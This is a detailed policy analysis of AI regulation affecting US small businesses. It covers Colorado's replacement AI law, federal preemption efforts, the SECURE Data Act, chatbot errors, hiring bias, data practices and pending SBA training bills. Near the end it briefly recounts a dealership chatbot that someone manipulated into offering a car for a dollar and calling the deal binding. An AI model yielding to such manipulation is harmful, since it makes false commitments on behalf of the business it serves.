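The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has also overstated one of its survey results. In an account of its lobbying, it says it released a report "proving patchwork AI regulations would negatively impact 77%" of small businesses that use AI. The 77% are AI users who agreed that limiting their access to AI would hurt their business. The survey had no question about patchwork regulations, and an owner could agree that losing access would hurt without opposing AI regulation.

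The claim about scaling down needs more care, because it is partly wrong and may still be too low. Crenshaw wrote that a third of owners would scale down their use of AI if they had to comply with "regulations like those in Colorado and California", and that "another fifth" would be less likely to use it at all. ACT gave the committee the same figures. The survey question, at least as the Chamber describes it, named neither state. It described rules that would require businesses to tell customers about AI, assess its risks, explain its effects and have people oversee important decisions. Owners could then choose any of these answers:

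- Our use of AI would get more expensive (33%).
- We would use fewer types of AI platforms (29%).
- We would use AI to do fewer tasks (28%).
- We would be less likely to use AI (21%).
- None of these (6%).

Expense was the only answer that a full third of owners chose. Owners could choose more than one answer, so the 21% may include many who also said they would use fewer platforms. But if everyone answered, 94% chose at least one drawback, and at most 33% chose only expense. At least 61% therefore expected to cut back in some way, which is more than Crenshaw's third and fifth combined.

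The owners made that prediction about rules they had just heard described, from a list with four drawbacks and no benefits. Competition pushes the opposite way. In the same survey, 80% of businesses using or planning to use AI said competitors' use had sped up their own plans. An owner might sincerely expect to cut back, then decide against it because a nearby competitor is using AI to answer customers at midnight.

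The question is also out of date. When owners answered it in June 2025, Colorado's law called for risk assessments, but the state had replaced that law with a lighter one by the time ACT sent its letter in July 2026.

### Colorado's law, from 2024 to 2027

Colorado's legislature passed its first AI law, Senate Bill 24-205, in 2024. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it in August 2025 because of concerns about its effects, according to S&P Global. The new date was 30 June 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April while a lawsuit continued.

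FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and that the governor signed it on 14 May. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. No business had to comply with either version in July, when the committee met, or in early December.

The 2024 law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments. The National Law Review points out that the new law has no exemption for small businesses. But the legislature removed the risk assessments, so small firms still don't have to do them. The new law also drops the legal protection that the old one gave companies following a recognized framework for managing AI risks, such as NIST's.

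### A 20-person firm that screens applicants

An imaginary heating contractor in Denver with 20 employees advertises for a dispatcher and gets 80 applications. The owner buys software to score and rank them, interviews the top eight applicants and hires one.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers this contractor. It applies when technology processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" about someone, which includes decisions about hiring, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. To materially influence a decision, the software's ranking has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. This ranking clearly met both conditions because it determined who got an interview. Under the law, the contractor is a deployer, meaning a business that uses the technology, and the software company is a developer.

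The law's exception for tools that organize information for human review would probably apply if the owner instead used AI only to summarize each application, without scoring, ranking or recommending anyone, and read all 80 summaries before choosing. The employment provisions also wouldn't cover hiring a freelance web designer, because they concern jobs that create or may create an employer-employee relationship.

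An owner who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank the applicants could be in a worse position than one who buys hiring software. The law would probably still treat him as a deployer, because he is using the ranking to choose whom to interview. But the chatbot company owes him documentation only if it marketed, configured or licensed the product for decisions like this. In a discrimination suit, the company may also be able to show that he used the chatbot in a way it never intended.

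From January, the contractor who bought hiring software would have four duties:

- **Tell applicants beforehand.** A clear notice next to the application form is enough, if it explains that AI will influence the decision and how to find out more.
- **Explain rejections.** Within 30 days of the decision, rejected applicants must get a plain-language description of the decision and the software's part in it. The message must also explain their rights and how to request details, such as the software's name and the kinds of data it used.
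- **Offer corrections and a human review.** A rejected applicant can ask how to correct wrong personal data and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the software and must look at the evidence, not just the score.
- **Keep records for three years.** They must be good enough to show that the firm complied.

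The software's seller must also tell the contractor the product's purpose, its known limits, the categories of data used to train it and how a person should review its results. If the seller withholds information the contractor needs for his notices, it must say so. In a discrimination case, courts divide fault between buyer and seller according to what each did wrong, and a contract can't make one pay for the other's violations. That helps small buyers, who rarely have the bargaining power to change a software company's terms.

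A rough calculation shows why an owner with 80 applications to read might be put off using AI. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,200 to prepare the notice and a standard rejection email, and the owner spends four hours learning the software's limits. The email goes to the 72 applicants he didn't interview. Five of them request a review, and each review takes half an hour. The firm has spent $1,200 and six and a half hours. The owner could have read all 80 applications himself in four hours, at three minutes each.

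With only one vacancy a year, the contractor would be better off reading the applications itself. A company of the same size that fills 20 vacancies would save about 80 hours of reading and would need most of the preparation only once. The law could therefore lead some small firms to stop screening with AI, as Crenshaw predicts, but mainly those that hire too rarely to save much time with it.

The law would not affect most of what small businesses do with AI. It does not cover marketing, which is one of the most common uses, or product recommendations, routine scheduling, sorting customer inquiries, and tools used only to draft or translate text for human review. A Colorado dental practice covered by the federal health privacy law is exempt from most of the duties when it makes decisions about patients, but not when it hires a receptionist.

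### What happens to a firm that breaks the law

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the new duties. A rejected applicant can't sue the contractor for forgetting to post a notice, but can still sue for discrimination under existing law. If the attorney general thinks the firm can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking it to court. He doesn't have to give that chance to firms that knowingly or repeatedly break the law.

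A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation. That would be a lot of money for a company with 20 employees, especially if a court treated every missing letter as a separate violation. However, a small contractor who makes an honest mistake is more likely to get a warning than a lawsuit. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year's work, assuming it would need less than half of one full-time employee.

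The attorney general must adopt rules on the rejection notices and the human reviews by 1 January. The law takes effect the same day, so businesses may have little time to study the final rules. Small firms can fairly complain about that, even if they accept the duties themselves.

### California and the proposals elsewhere

California, the other state that Crenshaw named, treats small firms very differently. Its rules on automated decisions require risk assessments, cybersecurity audits and notices before use, according to the Cicero Institute's *AI Will Empower Small Business Owners, If We Let It*, which opposes the patchwork. But the rules are part of the state's consumer privacy act, which covers a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $26 million, handles the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing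 such data. The 20-person contractor would almost certainly be exempt. Businesses that already use automated decision tools have until the start of 2027 to comply with the requirements for those tools.

The Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis by the Chamber, puts the cost of California's requirements at nearly $16,000 a year for a small business. That is about 0.06% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. A small website that is covered because it has many visitors could find it much harder to pay. The same analysis predicted that Colorado's law would result in 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output by 2030, but that forecast was for the 2024 law.

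Business groups have better examples in bills that haven't passed. The Cicero Institute quotes a New Jersey bill that defines an "artificial intelligence company" to include any entity that uses AI. As the institute reads it, a startup running an AI bookkeeping service would have to do safety tests every year and report to the state.

Cities may add their own rules. In October the New York City Council held a hearing on ten AI measures. Tomkowitz (2026), testifying for the Chamber, objected that one would require an outside body to validate AI systems before anyone could sell or deploy them. He also warned that the definitions of "chatbot" and "AI advertisement" could cover routine customer-service software. If he is right, a Brooklyn florist with a chatbot on her website might have to follow rules that Colorado wouldn't apply to her.

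### The case for state laws

Supporters of Colorado's first law included Consumer Reports, the state's AFL-CIO labor federation, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the ACLU of Colorado and Towards Justice. They argued that consumers needed protection because companies increasingly use hidden algorithms, according to S&P Global. For example, if the contractor's software misread an applicant's résumé and gave her a low score, she would get the same silence or polite refusal as any other rejected applicant. She couldn't correct a mistake she didn't know about, and the contractor might never learn that he had missed a good dispatcher.

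The replacement law gives her a way to find out, though it requires less of employers than the first one. Scace notes that the 2024 law required users of AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new one focuses on notice and similar duties. Consumer and civil rights groups still testified for the new law, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition and the Community Economic Defense Project, according to the Colorado General Assembly.

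Colorado's rewrite of the law is an argument for leaving states some room. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), supporters told senators that a working group set up by the governor had spent six months and hundreds of hours on the new version and had brought together an unusual range of interests. The state found problems in its law and changed it before any business had to comply. A mistake in a national law would apply everywhere, and Congress has not been quick to pass AI laws, so it may not be quick to correct one.

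Even if this argument is right, having several laws still costs firms money. Morgan Stevens of ACT, the App Association, wrote that 50 frameworks would "demand extensive compliance efforts" even if some were lenient. Colorado's flexibility adds a little to that cost, because a firm that prepared for the 2024 law has to check what has changed.

### Whether Washington has displaced state laws

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law overriding state AI laws in general. It came closest in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on them. The Chamber lists that vote among its achievements. The Senate removed the moratorium that July by 99 votes to 1.

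The president then tried to act without Congress. The executive order of 11 December 2025, which Crenshaw welcomed, set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Longterm Wiki. The Chamber had also persuaded the administration to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding on federal funding. Both measures put pressure on states without repealing any of their laws.

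The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has challenged every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since that order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's position that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase those laws. EPIC is right that an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration can ask a court to strike one down, but it has to show that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. The April ruling on Colorado's first law blocked enforcement only temporarily, and the state replaced that law less than three weeks later.

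The most detailed proposal in Congress came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft they released on 4 June. The 269-page draft would suspend some state laws for three years and require audits twice a year of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, though Trahan had helped write it. Labor unions and consumer advocates also opposed it, and an AI safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

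The draft might have done little for the Denver contractor even if it had passed. It would preempt state laws on the *development* of AI, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) explains. Colorado's notice and review requirements fall mostly on businesses that use AI, so a court could well decide that they aren't preempted. The Chamber wants broader preemption. In its 2025 report, it asks Congress to displace comprehensive state AI laws while letting state attorneys general enforce general laws on consumer protection, privacy and discrimination.

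There was still no comprehensive federal AI law in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork to outlast the election but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will have to be reintroduced.

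## Errors, bias and the data owners put into AI tools

Cisneros raised three risks at the hearing: false output, biased output and the undisclosed resale of customers' data. Under current law, a small business that uses AI usually bears the cost of false or biased output, even when the fault is in software it bought. Its protection against data resale depends mostly on the terms it accepted when it signed up.

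### How a false answer reaches a customer

A chatbot can write a plausible reply whether or not it has the facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues argue that developers make this worse by grading models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

Suppose a bicycle shop puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks whether she can return a helmet she has worn. The shop's policy page doesn't mention helmets, but the chatbot replies that she has 30 days, as many shops allow. The owner doesn't find out until the customer brings the helmet back.

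A British Columbia tribunal decided a similar dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterward. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. Air Canada argued it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

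The decision doesn't bind American courts, but a US business would probably fare no better. Businesses generally answer for what they tell customers, and many state consumer protection laws cover misleading statements even when they are unintentional. The owner would also find it hard to pass the loss on. In its standard terms, OpenAI tells users to check output for accuracy and caps its liability at $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is greater. Insurance may not cover the loss either. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

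A chatbot can cause problems for a business that doesn't use it. In August 2025 Stefanina's, a pizzeria in Wentzville, Missouri, asked customers to stop relying on Google's AI for the restaurant's specials, because people were turning up for deals that didn't exist. The restaurant presumably didn't have to honor deals it had never offered, but its staff had to deal with the complaints.

### How often AI gets ordinary work wrong

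AI error rates vary across business tasks. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), a study by Salesforce researchers, tested AI agents on sales and customer service work, such as checking whether a quote followed company policy. The best agents completed about 58% of tasks when they got all the information at once, and about 35% when they had to gather it through conversation. Models have since improved enough that both percentages are out of date. The gap between them still matters to owners because customers rarely explain everything in their first message.

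An AI tool can fail a task without stating anything false, and a person may catch the mistake, but people often don't check. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking it, and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes at work.

If the bicycle shop's chatbot handles 600 questions a month and gets even 2% wrong, it gives customers 12 wrong answers. The shop can apologize for a wrong closing time, but a wrong answer about how to fit a brake could lead to an injury. An owner can reduce the risk a good deal by limiting the chatbot to a short list of questions and sending the rest to a person.

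### How a hiring or lending tool disadvantages a group

Software can treat a group worse even when its data doesn't record who belongs to that group. A hiring tool trained on a company's past hiring decisions may mark down applicants with gaps in their work history. More women than men have such gaps, because more women leave work to raise children, so the tool would reject more women even without data on applicants' sex.

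Earnest, a student lender, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by Massachusetts. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A graduate who had never missed a payment could get a worse result because others from the same college had defaulted. Federal law against discrimination in lending also covers business loans, so small firms can face this problem as lenders or as borrowers.

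An employer is responsible for which job applicants it rejects, even if another company wrote the screening software. Federal law against race and sex discrimination covers employers with 15 or more workers, and the age discrimination law covers those with 20 or more. Many states' laws also cover smaller firms. The Denver contractor with 20 employees would therefore face claims under both federal laws if his screening software were biased.

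The law is less settled on whether the maker is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 employers that used its system turned him down. In July 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that he could sue Workday as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let age claims go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated. The case gives small employers little protection, because an applicant who can sue the maker can usually still sue the employer.

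An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to discrimination cases based on a tool's effects rather than anyone's intent. Private plaintiffs can still bring these cases under the employment laws, and so can states that have their own such laws.

Having a person make the final decision, as is usually advised, may help less than it seems to. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a study by Wilson and colleagues (2025), 528 people chose job candidates with the help of AI recommendations. When the recommendations strongly favored one race, people followed them about 90% of the time. An owner who checks only the software's top eight candidates also won't see anyone it wrongly left out.

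### What happens to text typed into a chatbot

When an owner pastes a supplier's contract into a chatbot, the text goes to the provider's servers. The provider usually stores it in the owner's chat history, and software scans it for misuse. Depending on the account, the provider may also use the text to train later models, or let staff or contractors read a sample of chats.

The three best-known providers had these terms at the start of 2026:

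| Provider | Personal accounts, free or paid | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | May train on chats unless the user turns this off | No training by default |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Trains on chats if the user leaves the setting on, and may then keep them for up to five years | No training by default |
| Google (Gemini) | May train on saved chats and have people read some; keeps those for up to three years | No training of general models and no human review without permission |

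A $20-a-month personal subscription has roughly the same data rules as a free account, so a firm whose employees use personal accounts gets the weaker protection even if they pay. Providers also change their terms. For example, Anthropic didn't train on ordinary consumer chats until it revised its policy in autumn 2025.

For the caterer who worries about her recipes, storage is probably a bigger risk than training. A model seldom repeats a passage that appeared once among billions of others, so a competitor is unlikely to get her price list by asking for it. But a company may lose the data it stores or have to hand it over. In May 2025, a federal court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, including those from its plan for small teams. The order lasted until September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20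 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed.

### Whether companies resell it

Cisneros's worry about resale doesn't match what the largest providers say they do. When Anthropic changed its training policy, it said that it does not sell users' data to third parties. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised not to sell data to advertisers. But a company can make money from conversations without selling them. Since December 2025, Meta has used what people tell its AI to choose which ads they see.

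The worry is much better founded for smaller products that sit between the user and the model. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that Urban VPN, a free browser extension with more than six million users, was copying their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants and passing them to an affiliated data broker. Urban VPN mentioned the practice in its privacy policy, but told users on its page in Google's extension store that their data was not being sold. A florist who installed the extension for safer browsing could have exposed every customer email she drafted with AI, even on a business account.

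The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can already punish this kind of deception. In 2024 it required Avast, an antivirus company, to pay $16.5 million for selling customers' browsing records after promising to protect their privacy. The same law applies to an AI company that breaks a promise about data. The law offers customers much less protection when a company discloses the sale in terms that few people read.

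### What the SECURE Data Act would do

The privacy bill that Crenshaw supported at the hearing, H.R. 8413, would give people more control over such data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act* (2026) would let consumers see, correct and delete the personal data a company holds about them, and take a copy elsewhere. They could also opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data and certain automated decisions. A company would have 45 days to respond, or 90 in complicated cases, and would need consent before using sensitive data such as a medical diagnosis or a precise location.

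Companies would also have to:

- collect only the data they reasonably need for purposes they have disclosed
- get consent before using data for an incompatible purpose
- keep data reasonably secure
- disclose any sale before they collect or sell the data

The last duty directly addresses Cisneros's concern. But the bill counts an exchange as a sale only if money changes hands, a definition that Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill SECURE Data Act* calls narrow. Giving data to an affiliate doesn't count at all, so a company like Urban VPN might argue that it sold nothing.

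The SECURE Data Act does little about bias. Crenshaw (2026), in *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, told the Energy and Commerce Committee that people could opt out of automated profiling in lending, employment and housing. The bill's definition covers denials of health care, housing and jobs, but not loans. The opt-out may also cover almost no job decisions, because the bill exempts data about job applicants and excludes people acting "in a commercial or employment context" from its definition of a consumer. The filed copy of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *SECURE Data Act* (2026), limits the opt-out to decisions made with no human involvement, so it would not apply if an employer glanced at the software's ranking before rejecting someone.

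### How it would treat small firms

Most small businesses would have no duties under the bill. It covers a company that handles the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and has revenue of at least $25 million, or one that handles the data of at least 100,000 and earns a quarter of its revenue from selling that data. Data used only to process a payment doesn't count, so card transactions alone wouldn't bring a busy café under the bill.

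For businesses below those limits, the Commerce Department would publish voluntary codes of conduct within two years. ACT (2026) cites the codes as a reason to pass the bill. Larger companies that follow an approved code would be presumed to comply with the law, but that presumption would do little for a firm the law doesn't cover. Following a code could still help a small software company convince a hospital or a bank that it handles data carefully.

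Small firms would gain more from the section on state laws. It bars states from enforcing any law that "relates to the provisions of this Act", with no exception for businesses too small for the federal rules. As written, it could free a small online shop from state privacy duties without imposing federal ones. Many small firms are already exempt from state privacy laws because of their size, but Quinlan (2026) reports in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that states are lowering their thresholds.

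The same gap would leave customers of small AI vendors with less protection. A company with 150,000 users and $10 million in revenue, a fifth of it from selling what those users type, would fall below both federal limits, and the bill would probably stop a state from filling the gap. Such a company is more likely than OpenAI or Google to do what Cisneros fears.

### Whether it would protect an owner's own information

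Hoang asked Congress to protect small-business data. The SECURE Data Act would protect some of the personal data that small businesses hold, but very little of their own business data.

The bill defines personal data as information that can be linked to a person. The caterer's recipes, supplier prices and plans for a second kitchen don't qualify. She also wouldn't usually count as a consumer, because she uses the chatbot for work. So she could not use the bill to make an AI company delete her recipes or stop training on them.

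Her customers would have somewhat better protection. If she pasted in a list of their names and food allergies, the AI company would be handling the list on her behalf and would have to follow her instructions. If the company trained its own models on the list, it would be using the data for its own purposes and would take on the bill's full duties. A customer could then ask the company to delete her details, but only if she knew the caterer had used the tool. The company could also refuse in some cases if it couldn't reasonably connect the request with the data, which is likely once the details are part of a trained model.

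For now, the caterer has to rely on her contract with the AI company and on trade secret law. Trade secret law requires her to have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and pasting it into an account whose terms allow training could weaken her claim. Congress could meet Hoang's request more directly with a short rule barring AI companies from training on or selling a business customer's input without clear consent, whether or not the input identifies anyone. The rule would apply to companies that sell AI, so it wouldn't add to small firms' compliance costs unless they sold AI themselves.

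### Objections and replies

Most critics accept the idea of a national privacy law but object to this bill's effect on stronger state laws. Tom Kemp, who runs California's privacy agency, said a federal law shouldn't remove protections that "tens of millions of people already depend on", according to Maynard Nexsen's *The SECURE Data Act*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center told Congress that 12 states require companies to honor a browser setting that opts people out of data sales everywhere, TechInformed reports. The bill would instead give the Commerce Department three years to study such settings.

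Some criticism of the bill is overstated. The bill allows consumers two free requests a year for each right, so someone could ask for a copy of her data twice and still ask for its deletion. Langworthy Watch's *SECURE Data Act* (2026), from a site critical of one of the bill's sponsors, wrongly says that consumers would get only two in total. The limit on excess data applies only to collection, as the site objects, but a separate clause restricts what a company may do with the data later.

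Crenshaw replies, as his colleague Durbin did, that the bill follows a model many states have enacted with bipartisan support. He adds that it would create rights that some of those states lack. He also defends its broad wording on state laws. An earlier bill would have displaced only what it "covered", which he argues would have forced Congress to match every state requirement to end the patchwork. He is probably right that narrower wording would leave more state rules standing, which is why Kemp prefers it.

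The two sides also disagree about lawsuits. Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and they would first have to give a company 45 days to fix a violation. Crenshaw opposes private suits because lawyers have filed more than 4,000 under old wiretapping laws over ordinary website tools, many against retailers. Small shops have good reason to fear such suits, but a 45-day warning is a weak deterrent to reselling data without disclosing it. A company that stopped selling data when notified, and promised not to start again, could argue that it had fixed the violation, even though the buyers would still have the data.

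### The bill's prospects

John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the bill on 21 April 2026. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) lists 11 sponsors, all Republicans. StateScoop reports that members split along party lines at a subcommittee hearing on 3 June. The committee had not voted on the bill by early December. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive privacy law passing in 2026 was "vanishingly small".

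If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its supporters will need to win over Democratic majorities that have so far wanted to keep the stronger state laws. Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama will add their own privacy laws in 2027, and Vermont will in 2028. Even if the new Congress passed the bill unchanged, the section displacing state laws would not take effect for another two years.

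## What the pending bills and federal programs would do

The privacy bill divided members by party, but before the July hearing the House had passed three narrower AI bills from the Small Business Committee with almost no opposition. Two would provide AI training or information to small-business owners, and the third would require the SBA to tell Congress how it uses AI. None of them gives the SBA more money or regulates businesses that use or sell AI.

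| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main duty | Deadline | Committee vote | House vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Main Street Act (H.R. 5764) | Alford (R), Scholten (D) | SBDCs advise and train owners on AI | None | 27–0, Nov. 2025 | 395–14, 20 Jan. 2026 |
| AI-WISE Act (H.R. 5784) | Scholten (D), Downing (R) | SBA puts AI courses online | 180 days after enactment | 27–0, Nov. 2025 | Voice vote, 20 Jan. 2026 |
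| SBA Artificial Intelligence Utilization Act (H.R. 8881) | Finstad (R), Latimer (D) | SBA reports on its own use of AI | 90 days after enactment, then yearly | Approved in May 2026 | Voice vote, 23 June 2026 |

### A new duty for the SBDCs

Federal law already lists 22 services that SBDCs have to provide, including help with succession planning and training run with the Patent and Trademark Office. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI for Main Street Act* would add a 23rd, helping owners evaluate AI. (It would also correct an old slip, since two of the existing services carry the same letter.)

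The centers would have to offer information, guidance and training on good practice and on building AI into a business. They would also have to cover specific uses of AI, such as planning for the unexpected, protecting data, improving cybersecurity and complying with regulations. They would publicize this help "to the extent practical".

The bill's wording on data covers only using AI to protect data, for example with software that spots a suspicious login. Hoang and Cisneros were worried about what happens to the data an owner gives to an AI company. A center could teach good practice on that, but the bill doesn't mention it. Regulatory compliance is a risky subject to include, because New York City's chatbot gave owners advice on it that would have had them break the law.

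The bill sets no deadline, no minimum amount of training and no requirement to report results, so a center that held one workshop a year might well comply. Its last section rules out any additional authorized spending. The section's heading refers to CUTGO ("cut as you go"), the House practice of not authorizing new spending without an equal cut elsewhere.

In the January debate, Williams said the bill would make AI help a "core duty" of the centers, while Velázquez said it would "allow" them to provide that help, according to the Congressional Record. Williams's description fits the bill's text better. The centers had been teaching AI since 2024, so they had little need for permission.

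Eleven Republicans and three Democrats voted against the bill, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of January 20, 2026* (2026). Nobody spoke against it. Williams brought all three AI bills to the floor under suspension of the rules. This procedure for uncontroversial bills limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds majority.

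### What the SBA would teach online

The House's *Artificial Intelligence Wisdom for Innovative Small Enterprises (AI-WISE) Act* goes into much more detail about content, listing ten topics for the SBA to cover as far as practicable. It would have the agency put courses and other material on its existing online learning platform, where anyone could use them.

Several of the ten topics match worries raised at the hearing. The caterer who fears for her recipes would learn how to follow a provider's terms and keep what she types private. The Denver contractor would learn how to keep a person involved in important decisions. Other topics are how AI models work and where they fail, how to manage their risks, deal with outside suppliers and keep up with the technology, which tasks AI does reliably, and whether a given tool is worth adopting.

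The remaining topic is how to tell whether software output comes from AI. This will be hard to teach if it means recognizing AI-written text, because detection tools make mistakes, but easier if it means finding out whether a program, such as payroll software, uses AI.

The courses must not favor one company's model or tool over another's. The SBA may still reuse private companies' material, so an AI developer's own tutorial could appear in a government course as long as the course as a whole stays neutral. The AI for Main Street Act has no neutrality rule, although the centers' current AI program is a partnership with Google.

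The SBA would have to consult NIST and a new advisory group. The group would include people who train or represent small businesses, as well as at least one AI expert each from the private sector, academia and an organization that works on reliable output and user privacy. An AI company's employee could therefore help decide what the SBA teaches about AI. The bill exempts the group from the federal law that generally opens advisory committees' meetings and records to the public.

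Keeping the courses up to date may be harder than writing them. When Anthropic changed its training policy in autumn 2025, for example, any lesson already written about the company's terms would have become wrong. The bill would require the SBA to keep the material current, again as far as practicable, but sets no schedule for reviewing it.

On the floor, Williams praised the bill for offering "information, not mandates", according to the Congressional Record. Velázquez supported it because AI output is prone to bias, misinformation and omissions, and she warned that a flawed model could cause a small business legal trouble. Both descriptions are fair, and neither party had much reason to object to a bill that only provides information.

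### The arguments in committee

All 27 members of the committee voted for both training bills on 18 November 2025. The transcript from the House Committee on Small Business (2026) shows only one amendment, a replacement text that Alford offered for his own bill. The speeches for the two bills were so alike that Scholten started to give the wrong one.

Both parties argued that small firms would fall behind large ones without help. Williams said many were struggling to keep up because they had limited resources, lacked training and worried about cybersecurity. He didn't mention regulation, which became a large part of the Republican case eight months later. A speech for a training bill would naturally emphasize training, but his list is close to what Hoang told the committee in July.

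Velázquez brought up a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, where someone had manipulated the chatbot into offering a Tahoe for a dollar and calling the deal legally binding. A short course could plausibly prevent such mistakes, since an owner who knows that customers can manipulate a chatbot won't let it quote prices.

The statistics cited at the hearing were weaker evidence than the anecdotes. Scholten cited Census data showing that nearly one in four businesses didn't know whether they would use AI in the next six months, and called this "untenable". But an owner can be well informed about AI and still not know whether she will use it in that time. Downing compared the 59% of Montana's small businesses that had adopted AI, a Chamber figure, with nearly universal adoption among Fortune 500 companies. A company with 50,000 employees almost certainly has somebody using AI, so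 the comparison is weak evidence of how well either group uses it.

Williams told the November meeting that nearly half of small businesses were using AI in some form. He gave a much higher figure in July, so the two figures probably come from different surveys.

OpenAI and Intuit sent letters supporting the AI-WISE Act, and the Small Business & Entrepreneurship Council, an advocacy group, sent one for the AI for Main Street Act. *Downing's AI-WISE Act Passes House* (Office of Congressman Troy Downing, 2026) quotes both companies. Intuit said owners needed education and trust before they could adopt "agentic AI", meaning AI that carries out tasks on its own, which companies were building into financial and marketing software of the kind Intuit sells. OpenAI welcomed the rule against favoring any provider. It makes the best-known chatbot, so it probably loses less from neutrality than a smaller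 competitor would gain from a recommendation.

The agreement ended later that morning, when the committee took up a bill to make permanent an SBA hotline for complaints about burdensome rules. Velázquez said owners were far more worried about inflation, tariffs and finding employees. When Williams pointed out that the hotline had received 96 inquiries, Velázquez asked whether he had seen them and whether they were about regulation. He had not seen them. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, after rejecting two Democratic amendments by 15 to 12. The members who disagreed about barriers in July had already disagreed about them in November, with equally little evidence about what owners were complaining about.

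### Making the SBA report on its own AI

The SBA would teach owners to use AI responsibly after neglecting its own duty to disclose how it uses the technology. Federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that the SBA had failed to comply for years, according to FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA's hand on AI reporting*. The SBA posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline. The committee approved H.R. 8881 in May, after GAO's report.

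The bill's text, in the Congressional Record (2026), requires more than an inventory. Each year the SBA would have to describe:

- how it uses AI and machine learning (software that finds patterns in data)
- the benefits and risks, including any risk to its own operations
- how it can keep people involved in important decisions
- how it can work out which tasks AI can and can't do reliably, and which tools are worth adopting

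The reports would go to the House and Senate small business committees, and the SBA would have to brief both within 30 days of sending each one.

If the SBA used AI to flag loan applications that looked fraudulent, an honest restaurant owner whose application it flagged might wait weeks for her money without learning why. Under the bill, the SBA would have to tell Congress about the tool, its risks and how staff could check its results. The owner would get no notice or appeal. Colorado's law would give more information to a job applicant whom a private employer rejects with the help of software.

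Williams supported the bill partly because he thinks AI could help the SBA detect fraud and improper payments. Finstad stressed that the bill neither requires the agency to use AI nor prevents it from doing so. Olszewski supported the bill as a safeguard, citing New York's chatbot.

The SBA ignored one reporting requirement for years and could ignore this one too, since the bill has no penalty for a late report. The bill also doesn't require the SBA to publish the reports, so owners and journalists might never see them. The briefings are probably more useful, because two committees would notice a missed briefing, while a missing entry in an online inventory is easy to overlook.

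### Training that already exists

America's SBDC, the association of the centers, launched its AI U program with Google in September 2024. Williams told the House that the program provides hands-on training, clinics and technical assistance. He and Alford presented the AI for Main Street Act as an extension of AI U, and Alford said the bill would make this help consistent across the country, including in rural towns. Neither said how many owners the program had reached or whether their businesses had done better.

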